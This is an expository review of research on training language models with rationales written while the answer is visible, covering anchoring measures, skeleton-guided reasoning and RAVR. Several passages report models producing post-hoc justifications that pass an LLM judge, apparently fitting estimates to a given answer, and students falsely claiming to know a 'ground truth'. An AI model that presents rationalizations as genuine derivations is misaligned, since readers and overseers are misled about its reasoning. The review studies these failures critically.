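The main experiment by Lee and colleagues used only problems that Qwen3-8B had solved unaided within two attempts, so showing the answers was unnecessary. STaR used rationalization only on questions the model had failed, which raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

Lee and colleagues therefore ran a version closer to STaR. They collected answer-blind rationales for the problems the model could solve and added answer-conditioned ones for those it had failed. For Qwen3-8B, the added rationales made up 45.8% of the combined training set and lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they made up 27.6% and lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 90.7%. These drops were smaller than in the main experiment, but they occurred even though the added rationales gave the models new problems to learn from.

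This is good evidence against adding such rationales to the training of a model that already scores near the maximum on the test. Qwen3-8B could gain at most five points on MATH-500 but could lose many more. GPT-J, the much weaker model in the STaR experiments, had far less existing ability that training could damage.

Goncharov and colleagues also tried showing the teacher the answer only for questions it had got wrong. The teacher received its own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and continued the text as if it had just noticed a mistake. When students could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, their average accuracy was 52.5% with the corrected rationales and 51.6% with the teacher's original ones. With half that limit, it was 52.7% and 52.8% respectively. Correcting the failures made little difference, even though it also replaced wrong answers with right ones, which ought to have helped.

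Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *HEAL*. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, made 30 attempts at each of 919 AIME problems from earlier years. If fewer than half succeeded, it made 30 more with the answer in its prompt. If at most one had succeeded, the researchers also took ten failed attempts and cut each one just before an early point where the model's uncertainty rose sharply. The teacher then continued each attempt with the answer in view. About 39% of the final training set was answer-conditioned.

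For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained students on answer-blind rationales alone, giving the teacher the same number of attempts, up to 260 on the hardest problems. A 14-billion-parameter student averaged 51.1% over five tests with this data and 58.9% with HEAL. Two smaller students gained 6.1 and 2.8 points from HEAL. Answer-conditioned rationales for hard problems can evidently add something that more answer-blind attempts do not.

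HEAL also differs from the comparison in its filter and in its training order, which runs from easier to harder material. In the paper's ablations with the 14-billion-parameter student, mixing all the data instead of ordering it lowered the average to 54.7%, and leaving out the filter lowered it to 54.2%. Both are still about three points above the answer-blind result, so neither the filter nor the ordering alone accounts for the advantage. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so small differences between them may be noise.

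The filter looks for the kind of line that Lee and colleagues deleted. At each step *sₜ* of a rationale, it calculates

*Rₜ* = PPL(*sₜ*) / [NLL(*a*) + 0.01].

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is higher when the teacher model assigns the step a lower probability given the question and the earlier steps. NLL(*a*) measures the teacher's remaining uncertainty about the correct answer *a* after the step. An ordinary step might have a perplexity of 2 and leave an uncertainty of 3, for a ratio of about 0.7. A step that suddenly announces the answer might have a perplexity of 5 and leave an uncertainty of 0.02, for a ratio of 167. The filter ignores the last two steps, where a solution should state its answer, and removes the 20% of rationales with the highest peak ratios.

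In *ExPO*, Zhou and colleagues propose two conditions for a good training example on a problem the model keeps failing. The model should be reasonably likely to write the example itself, and the reasoning should make the correct answer more likely than the model's own attempt does. A rationale that opens by announcing the answer easily meets the second condition, since anyone who reads it can repeat the answer. A filter that rewarded certainty about the answer would therefore favor such rationales. Only the first condition counts against them, because a model that can't solve the problem is unlikely to open with the right answer.

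Given these results, the advice to generate rationales without the answer is well supported only for problems that a model can solve in a few attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of the AIME 2025 problems, and for such problems a practical amount of sampling may not produce an answer-blind rationale. Lee and colleagues did not report adding derive-first rationales, or rationales without the early line, for failed problems only. That would be the most useful next comparison, since the 4.0-point drop in their STaR-like experiment may come largely from lines a developer could remove.

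### Teachers that cannot do the task

The argument for showing the teacher the answer is stronger on tasks where even the best available teacher is usually wrong. Rao (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to classify photographs, micrographs and X-rays from industrial inspection, using only 18 to 30 labelled images per task. On the hardest task, grading the stones used in concrete, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 24.1% of the time without examples. GPT-4.1, which wrote the explanations for training, scored 29.6% on the same task with reference images.

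GPT-4.1 received each training image with its correct label and wrote three explanations of why that label applied and similar ones did not. For a weld, an explanation might cite "scattered small dark circular spots", which are consistent with trapped gas, and the absence of the sharp lines of a crack. The small model was trained on these explanations and the plain labels. Rao compared it with a model trained on the labels alone and another trained on each labelled image four times to match the number of training steps.

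| Task | Test images | Labels only | Labels only, four times over | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones for concrete | 108 | 75.2% | 74.1% | 77.8% |
| Steel surface defects | 360 | 63.6% | 63.1% | 66.4% |
| Steel microstructure | 120 | 64.4% | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Weld defects | 240 | 73.3% | 72.9% | 75.0% |

Training on the explanations beat training on the plain labels on every task with all four random seeds. But the gains are small, between 1.7 and 4.4 points, or about three to ten test images per task. The 16 successes are not independent, because the seeds changed only the training process and reused the same images. When the number of training steps was matched, repeating the labels worked better than the explanations on steel microstructure.

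Rao also tested a condition in which the teacher did not see the answer. This lowered accuracy on the concrete task to 57.4%, which is 17.8 points below training on labels alone. On welds, where the teacher was right 63.7% of the time, it made no difference. Rao concludes that showing the answer is essential, but this comparison is much less controlled than the one by Lee and colleagues. It covers two of the four tasks and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher instead of GPT-4.1. It also has no correctness filter, so the small model trained on Gemini's labels as well as its reasoning. Three-quarters of those labels were wrong on the concrete task, which would lower accuracy with any method.

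A filter would hardly have worked on the concrete task, since it would have left about four of the 18 training images to cover nine classes. A fairer control would have the teacher describe each image without knowing the label and then attach the correct label to the description. If training on these descriptions worked as well, the gain would come from describing images rather than from explaining known answers.

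It is also doubtful whether the explanations describe what GPT-4.1 detected in the images. The prompt described each class and how it differs from similar ones, so a model that usually can't grade the stones could write a convincing explanation from the label and that description without finding the features in the image. Such text might still help the small model by repeating what distinguishes the classes.

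The early-answer problem may not arise in this setting. The test prompt calls for a label in a fixed format, like the label-only training examples, so the small model probably answers without writing an explanation first. If so, training on the explanations changed how the model processes images, but the model never had to produce sound reasoning.

In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) used a teacher model that diagnosed 15.5% of cases correctly on its own. They gave it 18,388 case reports with the correct diagnoses, then used its rationales to train a much smaller student to write out its reasoning. The teacher often wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy", and the student learned to write similar ones. The student claimed to know the "ground truth" in 33.9% of its test responses, although it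 had not been given one, and it named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those responses.

Deleting these phrases from the training data raised the student's accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The one-line deletion by Lee and colleagues was the same kind of repair but had a much larger effect. Their measure, AFR, can miss this problem. The prompt had told the teacher to mention the diagnosis only at the end of its reasoning, where AFR would not count it, but the student still learned to cite an answer key it didn't have.

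Singh, Pathak and Singh did not train a student on answer-blind rationales or on the diagnoses alone, so the value of the rationales is unknown. A simple keyword search that found the most similar training case and returned its diagnosis was right 39.4% of the time, twice as often as their best student.

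## Measuring how far the visible answer steers a rationale, and trying to reduce it

A visible answer can steer a rationale by narrowing what the model considers from the first line onwards. This can happen even when the rationale contains no mention of the "ground truth" for a developer to find and delete. Peng and colleagues call this effect "anchoring", and they tried to measure it and then reduce it.

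They took their requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Many of these requests have no short correct answer, so the "answer" is a whole response and can't be checked with a correctness filter. Qwen3-Max, a large model from the same family as Qwen3-8B, wrote several drafts of each response, scored them and merged the best parts, repeating this over several rounds. Another model then received the request and the finished response, and wrote reasoning that might have led from one to the other.

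Rationales written with the answer in view can be unusable. When a user asked why teenage fans imagine romances between footballers, one rationale included the step "Identify Key Themes from the Provided Response". A student model trained on that rationale would learn to consult a response it hasn't written yet.

### Three measures of anchoring

**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's wording that turns up in the rationale. For a rationale *R* and an answer *A* of |*A*| tokens, it is

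LCS(*R*, *A*) / |*A*|,

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the answer is "83 and 97" and the rationale contains "83 goes in 97 times", the two share "83 … 97", so the score is two words out of three. A model can lower this score just by paraphrasing.

**Trajectory anchoring** is the average fall in the model's uncertainty about the next token when the answer is visible. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, *H* = −∑ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible next tokens. It is 0 bits when the model is certain and 4 bits when 16 tokens are equally likely. Apart from scaling, the measure is

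(1/*T*) ∑ [*Hₜ*(*Q*) − *Hₜ*(*Q*, *A*)],

where *T* is the number of tokens in the rationale. Both entropies refer to the same position in the same text. The only difference is whether the prompt contains the question alone or the question and the answer.

Suppose a rationale for factoring 8,051 reads "Try 83. It goes in exactly 97 times", and consider four of its words, with invented but reasonable probabilities:

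| Next word | Uncertainty with question only | Uncertainty with answer visible | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 4 bits (16 primes equally likely) | 1 bit (83 or 97) | 3 |
| exactly | 1 bit ("exactly" or "nearly") | 0 | 1 |
| 97 | 0 (the division settles it) | 0 | 0 |
| times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average fall is 1 bit per word. A rationale that tried every prime in order would score close to zero, because the next number to try is the same whether or not the answer is visible.

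But averaging can hide steering that is concentrated in a few words. If the jump to 83 came in an otherwise routine 400-word rationale, the same 4 bits would give an average of only 0.01. Lee and colleagues repaired most of the damage from their worst rationales by deleting one line, about 1.4% of the text, and a line like that might barely change an average over all tokens.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which token the model prefers. Suppose the model would choose "2" with 90% probability and "83" with 10%, and seeing the answer reverses these probabilities. The answer has redirected the rationale, but the entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the measured fall is zero.

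**Probabilistic anchoring** is the share of the answer's surprise that the rationale removes. Let ℓ(*A* | *Q*) be the average log₂ probability per token that a scoring model gives the answer after reading the question, and ℓ(*A* | *Q*, *R*) the same average after it has also read the rationale. The score is

[ℓ(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − ℓ(*A* | *Q*)] / [−ℓ(*A* | *Q*)],

with anything below 0 counted as 0. If the answer costs 2 bits per token given the question and 1.5 bits after the rationale, the score is 25%.

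In practice the scores were much lower. Ordinary answer-conditioned rationales removed 5.8% of the surprise on average, and about one in twenty made the response less predictable. A long chat response contains hundreds of small wording choices that no sensible line of reasoning would determine. A complete solution to a problem with a short numerical answer would score close to 100%.

### Good reasoning also makes the answer predictable

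That last point makes probabilistic anchoring hard to interpret. A real derivation of the factors of 8,051 might note that the next square above it is 8,100, or 90², and that the difference is 49, or 7², so the number is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Anyone who reads this can predict the answer with near certainty, but so can anyone who reads a rationale that says only "The factors are obviously 83 and 97." Both would score close to 100%, while a confused attempt that led nowhere would get the ideal score of zero.

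Peng and colleagues acknowledge that valid reasoning should have some predictive power, and they treat only a disproportionately high score as a sign of anchoring. But they don't give a way to calculate what score would be proportionate for a given question.

People who study explanations met this problem years earlier. *RORA* (2024) points out that a bad rationale can score very highly on informativeness by restating the answer. But *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argues that giving away the answer does not make an explanation bad. It estimates that a model could work out the answer from a human-written explanation alone about 85% of the time for CommonsenseQA and about 97% for a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another.

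To correct for this, they sorted explanations into those that give the answer away and those that don't. Within each group, they measured how much an explanation improved an observer's predictions compared with the question alone, then averaged the two groups' results with equal weight. This stops a large number of giveaways from dominating the score. But it doesn't distinguish a derivation from a restatement, since both give the answer away and help the observer.

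The clearest sign of the ambiguity is that another group trained a model to increase nearly the same quantity. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a seven-billion-parameter teacher each question with its solution and rewarded it for explanations that made the solution more probable to a student model. They saw that this reward alone would be highest for an explanation that simply repeated the solution. So they subtracted a penalty:

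reward = (how predictable the solution becomes) − λ × (how far the teacher's word choices depart from the student's).

The penalty, weighted by λ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities, with the solution in view, and the student's, with only the question and the explanation so far. A sudden "83" raises the penalty because the student gives it a low probability. The penalty is related to trajectory anchoring but avoids both of the weaknesses above. In the example where seeing the answer swaps the probabilities of "2" and "83", the divergence is about 2.5 bits, although the entropy doesn't change. Cetin and colleagues also add the largest single divergence to the average, so that a long explanation cannot dilute the penalty for one unexplained leap.

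They then trained students on the teacher's explanations of 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. Averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a seven-billion-parameter student scored 49.5%, compared with 46.6% after training on cleaned-up reasoning that much larger models had written without the answer. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the scores were 73.2% and 71.5%. The margins are small (on AIME, each is one problem out of 30), and the two sets of data came from different teachers. Still, a small teacher given the solutions at least matched far larger ones working without them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that answer-conditioned rationales are always worse. Rewarding predictability seems safe as long as something else penalizes leaps in reasoning.

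The anchoring measures can move in opposite directions. In one of their own variations, Peng and colleagues asked for one developed paragraph per step of reasoning, with checks tied to concrete facts or calculations. Lexical and trajectory anchoring fell, and a judge found that slightly more rationales aimed at the right kind of response, but probabilistic anchoring rose from 40.8 to 44.1 on a rescaled version of the measure. Peng and colleagues count the rise as a drawback, though it could equally mean that more concrete reasoning got closer to the answer.

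### Telling the model to hide the answer

The obvious way to reduce anchoring is to tell the model not to use what it has seen, as Khanna and colleagues did with their security alerts. Peng and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with two suppression prompts. The ordinary prompt, adapted from Cetin and colleagues, instructs the model to explore, reflect and backtrack in its explanation on the way to the solution. One suppression prompt adds three warnings that the explanation must not state or hint at any information from the solution. The other adds that after any leak "you will be severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

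When Qwen3-4B wrote the rationales, suppression lowered lexical anchoring slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. These scores are on a scale set by reference texts. The unscaled trajectory score also rose by about 10%, from 31.5 to 34.7. So the rationales used a little less of the answer's wording, but the model's choice of words depended more on the answer.

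The rise is less secure than it looks. It was much smaller when Qwen3-8B wrote the rationales. The paper has also changed since its first version, which measured entropic anchoring in place of trajectory anchoring. Entropic anchoring is high when a rationale's uncertainty stays flat overall but jumps erratically from step to step, a pattern that Peng and colleagues associated with rationalization. The abstract that Peng and colleagues published with the conference still reports that suppression raises entropic and probabilistic anchoring. Across the two versions, the evidence is mixed:

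| Measure | Model writing the rationales | Ordinary prompt | Told to hide the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory anchoring | Qwen3-4B | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Trajectory anchoring | Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| Entropic anchoring (first version) | Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| Entropic anchoring (first version) | Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Probabilistic anchoring (first version) | Qwen3-4B | 37.0 | 43.6 |
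| Probabilistic anchoring (revised, unscaled) | Qwen3-4B | 5.8% | 5.6% |

The scales differ between measures, so only the direction of each change is comparable. Values rise in four of the six rows and fall in two, and the revised figures for probabilistic anchoring contradict the original ones. The results support the conclusion that removing the answer's words from a rationale doesn't remove the answer's influence. Whether suppression increases that influence depends on the model and the measure.

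Peng and colleagues explain the stronger claim with an analogy from psychology. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, which Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes attributes to having to keep checking for the forbidden thought. A model told not to reveal an answer might likewise have to keep representing the answer in order to avoid it. The first version of the paper presented this partly as a formal proposition, but the revised version calls it a hypothesis and lists ways to test it. If the hypothesis is right, suppression should make the model attend more to the answer while it writes, and the answer should be easier to read from the model's internal activity. Altering that activity should also change the rationale more. Peng and colleagues left these tests to future work.

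Another, simpler explanation may be that the prompts rule out honest derivation. They forbid any hint of the response's content, but reasoning about a request normally covers the points that the response will make. A writer can avoid all of those points only by keeping the response in view. This would also help explain why the derive-first prompt used by Lee and colleagues, which allowed the answer at the end, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

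### Writing an abstract plan first

Peng and colleagues' alternative is to give the model something else to follow. In structural skeleton-guided reasoning (SSR), the model works in two stages:

1. It reads the question and the answer and writes a skeleton, a numbered list of short steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a brief summary of what the step does. The summary should describe the operation without its result, so "calculate the ratio" is acceptable and "calculate 0.5" is not.
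2. It writes the full rationale, following the skeleton step by step.

The answer stays in the prompt during both stages, so the rationales are still conditioned on it. The method's success depends on whether the skeleton draws the model's attention away from the answer.

Keeping the answer out of a skeleton is difficult. *SSR-RCoT-16K*, the description of a dataset that Peng and colleagues released, illustrates the method with a question about why the Moon looks larger near the horizon, and the answer is that this is an illusion. The skeleton's second step is to separate a change in physical size from "perceptual interpretation", and its third is to check the explanation against "known visual-illusion framing", so someone who read only the skeleton would know the answer.

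There is a mathematical argument for the method, but it covers only half of it. The information that a rationale carries about the answer, beyond what the question already gives, satisfies

*I*(*A*; *R* | *Q*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *S* | *Q*) + *I*(*A*; *R* | *Q*, *S*),

where *S* is the skeleton. The first term on the right is what the skeleton reveals. Choosing among eight labels conveys at most 3 bits, so the labels of a ten-step skeleton can convey at most 30 bits, plus whatever leaks through the summaries and the number of steps. This is little compared with a long chat response, but 30 bits are enough to pick out one answer from a billion, so the limit means nothing for a problem with a numerical answer. The second term is what the rationale reveals in addition to the skeleton. It has no useful limit, because the model can still see the answer when it writes the rationale.

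Peng and colleagues describe that second term as the theory's main "escape hatch". The direct way to close it would be to hide the answer in the second stage and have the model write from the question and the skeleton alone, but they did not report such a test. Instead, they swapped the visible answer for a different one, generated the rationale again and measured how much of the text changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change in wording was 0.812 with the ordinary prompt and 0.799 with a skeleton. A second measure, based on the content words the two texts share, gave 0.903 and 0.856. The differences between the two prompts are small, and some of the change would occur even with the same answer, since a model rarely writes the same text twice.

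The anchoring scores did improve. In one comparison using Qwen3-4B, lexical anchoring fell from 41.9 with the ordinary prompt to 30.3 with skeleton-guided rationales, trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 33.3, and unscaled probabilistic anchoring from 5.8% to 4.6%.

The timing is less favourable. Peng and colleagues also measured how predictable the response had become partway through each rationale, much as the truncation test does for short answers. After the first tenth of the text, skeleton-guided rationales had reduced the surprise by 0.035 bits per token of the response, against 0.018 for ordinary ones. They were still ahead at the halfway point, but the ordinary rationales had overtaken them by the three-quarter mark and finished at 0.141 bits against 0.111. So the skeleton mostly reduces how much the rationale reveals towards the end, where a good derivation would be expected to reach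 its conclusion, and doesn't delay information about the answer.

The skeleton prompt also differs from the ordinary one in ways unrelated to planning. It includes instructions to build the derivation gradually and avoid restating the response, and it sets the number and length of the paragraphs. Some of these instructions are prohibitions. If forbidding a model to reveal something always made that thing influence its writing more, the rule against putting results in the skeleton should backfire too.

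### What students learned from these rationales

Peng and colleagues tested whether lower anchoring makes better training data. They had Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, write rationales for 100,000 LMArena requests with each prompt, then trained several smaller models on each set.

Peng and colleagues also tested a distilled version of the skeleton method, because models that were only prompted often left out labels or put results in the skeleton. Qwen3-Max wrote reference reasoning for a separate set of requests, and Qwen3-235B divided it into steps and wrote a skeleton for each piece. They trained a copy of Qwen3-235B on these examples, which then wrote the 100,000 rationales for the students.

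ArenaHard, the test closest to the training data, contains 750 difficult user requests, and another model judges the responses. AIME 2025 covers competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science, two subjects that the training data hardly covered.

| Rationales used for training | AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | ArenaHard, Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | ArenaHard, Qwen3-32B |
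|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 70.0 | 58.1 | – | 73.3 | 64.1 | – |
| Ordinary prompt | 33.3 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Told to hide the answer | 35.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 68.8 |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 33.3 | 51.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Skeleton | 40.0 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 70.1 |
| Distilled skeleton | 44.2 | 56.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

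Qwen3-8B solved 21 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 10 after training on ordinary answer-conditioned rationales. With the distilled skeleton method, it solved about 13, recovering roughly 30% of the loss. The pattern on GPQA-Diamond was similar but smaller, and Qwen3-32B with the distilled method finished slightly above its untrained score.

The experiment can't show that the falls in the first two rows come from showing the answer, because it includes no student trained on answer-blind rationales for the same requests. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the training data, which contain nothing comparable to contest mathematics. Four passes through 100,000 chat examples might damage a specialized skill regardless of who wrote the rationales or whether the writer could see the answer.

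The length of the rationales may also have mattered. The skeleton prompt specifies six to twelve short paragraphs, and in two of the paper's smaller comparisons the rationales averaged about 330 to 360 tokens. Models like Qwen3-8B normally use thousands of tokens on a contest problem. If the student models learned to keep their reasoning as short as their training examples, their AIME scores would drop even if every example were a genuine derivation.

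Lee and colleagues did include the missing control on mathematics problems, and found a 27-point gap on AIME between the two kinds of rationale. This makes it more plausible that the visible answer contributed to the fall here, but doesn't show how much.

The answer-conditioned sets can be compared more cleanly because they share the same requests and responses. Among them, the skeleton methods did best on almost every test, and the ordinary skeleton prompt tied with the ordinary prompt on AIME for the larger student. Student performance is less clearly linked to anchoring. Suppression raised trajectory anchoring, yet all four students that Peng and colleagues trained did slightly better on ArenaHard with suppressed rationales than with ordinary ones. All four did worse on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation. For Qwen3-8B, the MultiChallenge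 score fell from 38.2 to 35.5, and to 33.0 with the threat. If trajectory anchoring measured the quality of training data, scores on the two tests should have moved in the same direction. The published anchoring scores also come from rationales written by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, whereas the students trained on rationales from a model about thirty times larger than the 8-billion-parameter one.

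### Against answer-blind rationales

A smaller experiment does include answer-blind data. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 16,000 examples of each kind and tested it on ArenaHard:

| Training data | ArenaHard |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| Answer-blind rollouts | 45.2 |
| Answer-blind rollouts, best of three | 46.7 |
| Answer-conditioned, ordinary prompt | 44.0 |
| Answer-conditioned, told to hide the answer | 45.5 |
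| Answer-conditioned, told to hide it, with a threat | 45.8 |
| Skeleton | 48.2 |
| Distilled skeleton | 55.1 |

A rollout is a model's own attempt at the request, including its reasoning. Each score is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so the scores for the first five kinds of training data are hard to tell apart. Showing the answer did little or no measurable harm here, a very different result from the one in mathematics. That makes sense if most of the harm comes from skipping steps in a derivation, since many ArenaHard requests don't call for a long derivation. The judge also compares the final responses, so a student can gain a good deal by learning the writing style of Qwen3-Max.

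The comparison between answer-blind and answer-conditioned data is also poorly controlled. According to *SSR-RCoT-16K*, answer-blind data from three models gave scores of 30.4, 36.3 and 43.8, while the answer-conditioned rationales all came from Qwen3-235B or its fine-tuned copy. The choice of model evidently affects the score far more than the choice between answer-blind rollouts and ordinary answer-conditioned rationales, a difference of one point. The dataset's description lists no student trained on the responses alone, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 25.8 to about 45 comes from the reasoning.

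The distilled skeleton method's score of 55.1 is well outside the margin of error. The most obvious explanation other than the skeletons is that the model that wrote those rationales had first trained on reasoning from Qwen3-Max. None of the other answer-conditioned sets came from a model trained this way. Peng and colleagues did not test a version trained on the same reasoning without skeletons.

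Their ablations with the larger dataset partly answer this. The distilled method scored 59.5 on ArenaHard. Removing the labels lowered this to 55.8, and removing the summaries lowered it to 53.4. When the model wrote the skeleton and the reasoning together, instead of finishing the skeleton first, the score was 52.2, only 1.4 points above the ordinary prompt. If most of the gain had come from learning from Qwen3-Max, it should have remained after that change. Planning before writing seems to make answer-conditioned rationales more useful, at least for chat requests, even though the model can see the answer while it plans.

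## The model that sees the answer as teacher: RAVR and on-policy self-distillation

Peng and colleagues generated all their rationales before training began, so the model that wrote them with the answers in view could not adapt to the model that learned from them. Two methods from 2026 use a single language model in both roles during training, giving it the question and the answer in one role and only the question in the other. In RAVR, short for Reference-Answer-guided Variational Reasoning, the informed model writes rationales for the uninformed one to learn from. In on-policy self-distillation, the informed model only scores each word of the uninformed model's own attempt.

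### Explaining an answer instead of finding it

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RAVR*, start from the cognitive science idea that people often find it easier to explain a given answer than to work one out. A learner who knows the answer can reconstruct the steps that lead to it instead of searching through every possible step. The answer also helps the learner notice mistakes, because faulty reasoning usually leads to a different answer. Lin and colleagues expect language models to benefit in the same way.

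They support this with a short proof. Let *x* be the question, *y* its correct answer and *z* a rationale. The usefulness of a rationale is *u*(*z*) = *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing it. Let μ be the average usefulness of the rationales that the model writes from the question alone, and assume that it is above zero. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the answer multiplies the probability of each rationale by *u*(*z*) / μ, so useful rationales become likelier and useless ones rarer. The average usefulness is then

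E[*u*²] / μ = μ + Var(*u*) / μ,

which is never lower than μ.

Suppose a model writes one of two rationales with equal probability. It answers correctly 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second, so the average usefulness, μ, is 50%. Conditioning on the answer changes the rationales' probabilities to 90% and 10%, which raises the average usefulness to 82%.

The proof is correct, but it applies to the posterior over rationales, whereas RAVR puts the answer in the prompt. Lin and colleagues treat the distribution this prompt produces as an approximation of the posterior, but the proof does not bound the difference between them. The definition of usefulness adds to the problem, because under it a rationale that only states the answer is as useful as a complete derivation.

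### How RAVR trains the model in both roles

For each question, RAVR goes through these steps:

1. The model receives the question and the answer. It thinks privately, then writes a monologue as if it were solving the problem for the first time.
2. A program discards the private thinking and puts the monologue where the model's thinking would normally go when it sees only the question.
3. The program adds the words "The answer is" and measures how probable the correct answer is at that point.
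4. The monologue earns a reward if it makes the correct answer more probable than the model's own answer-blind reasoning does.

If *z′* stands for the answer-blind rationales, the reward is

reward(*z*) = max{0, log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − average of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z′*)}.

From this, RAVR subtracts reward(*z*) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the answer in its prompt. Reducing the divergence makes the uninformed model more likely to write the monologue, and makes the informed model less likely to take leaps that are improbable under the uninformed one. A monologue that is no better than the uninformed model's own reasoning gets no reward, so it doesn't affect that model.

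Both models train on the informed model's explanations, and the uninformed model also trains on its own attempts, made without seeing the answer. Cetin and colleagues also combined a reward for predictability with a penalty for leaps in reasoning, but their teacher needed complete worked solutions and they trained their students separately. RAVR needs only the final answer, which can be a single word.

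Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on general questions or on mathematics, then tested it on two general benchmarks and four mathematical ones. They compared RAVR with GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions on which every attempt gets the same reward. They also compared it with VeriFree and RLPR, which, like RAVR, reward reasoning for making the correct answer probable but, unlike RAVR, never show the model the answer.

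| | GPQA-Diamond, trained on general questions | Average of six tests, trained on general questions | Average of six tests, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.5% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| VeriFree | 28.6% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
| RLPR | 30.9% | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| GRPO | 35.0% | 43.5% | 43.3% |
| DAPO | 35.4% | 42.4% | 44.3% |
| RAVR | 40.9% | 44.8% | 45.0% |

RAVR has the highest averages, 0.8 to 1.3 points above the best alternative. With Qwen3-4B, RAVR averaged 61.1% and GRPO 60.1%. RAVR's lead is much larger on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test.

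The 8,192-token limit on responses makes these results harder to interpret. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B averaged 7,805 tokens on AIME 2024, so it must often have reached the limit before answering. Under such a limit, any training that shortens the reasoning can raise accuracy. RAVR's largest advantage came under the tightest limit, 2,048 tokens, where Qwen3-8B averaged 38.4% after RAVR and 29.4% after GRPO.

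In one ablation, Lin and colleagues removed the reward for usefulness but still pulled the model towards its answer-conditioned monologues. It did worse than with GRPO on both datasets. Imitating unselected explanations was thus worse than never seeing the answer, which agrees with the controlled comparison by Lee and colleagues. When Lin and colleagues dropped the divergence term, so that the model without the answer no longer imitated the monologues, they still saw slight gains on mathematics. They suggest that seeing the answer to a mathematics problem does little beyond flagging errors and preventing overthinking, so the model reasons in much the same way with or without it.

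### Can a judge tell derivation from justification?

In the pilot experiment for RAVR, Lin and colleagues took 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts, gave the model the answers, and asked it to derive the reasoning. GPT-5 judged 28 of the 50 rationales to be correct and independent of the answer. STaR introduced rationalization for questions like these, so this success rate would be impressive if GPT-5 could tell a derivation from a post-hoc justification.

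The judge's instructions define independence as the absence of "obvious traces" of the answer, such as a statement that the writer knows it. The model's instructions forbid it to mention or imply that it has seen the answer, so a model that follows them will usually pass the judge's test, whatever role the answer played.

In one published example, the question is which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that it actually produces. The correct answer is geothermal. Without the answer, the model estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric and 50–60% for geothermal, and chose hydroelectric. Given the answer, it wrote in its private thinking: "The reference answer is D: geothermal. But I need to figure out why." It then put hydroelectric at 40–60% and geothermal at 60–70%, and later raised geothermal to 80–90%. The judge saw only the monologue that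 followed and found that it showed "no signs of relying on" the answer.

Lin and colleagues point out that the new estimates are more accurate, and the answer may have prompted the model to recall facts it had passed over. Alternatively, the model may have adjusted the numbers until they fitted the answer. The monologue would look the same in both cases. Giving the model "hydroelectric" or "tidal" as the answer would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the source given as the answer always received the highest estimate, the estimates would depend on the conclusion they were supposed to support.

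A larger analysis covered 85 questions that the model had failed eight times, with eight answer-conditioned rationales for each. GPT-5.1 sorted these 680 rationales by whether they were valid and whether they seemed independent of the answer:

| | Number | Average gain in log-probability of the correct answer | Average "post-hoc" score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, seemingly independent | 218 | 4.97 | 2.01 |
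| Valid, visibly dependent | 55 | 4.11 | 3.00 |
| Invalid, seemingly independent | 206 | 2.09 | 3.39 |
| Invalid, visibly dependent | 201 | 3.27 | 4.23 |

At least one rationale was valid and seemingly independent for 62% of the questions, similar to the pilot. But only 32% of the rationales met that standard, and 60% were invalid. Most of the invalid ones still ended with the correct answer, so a filter for correct answers would have kept them.

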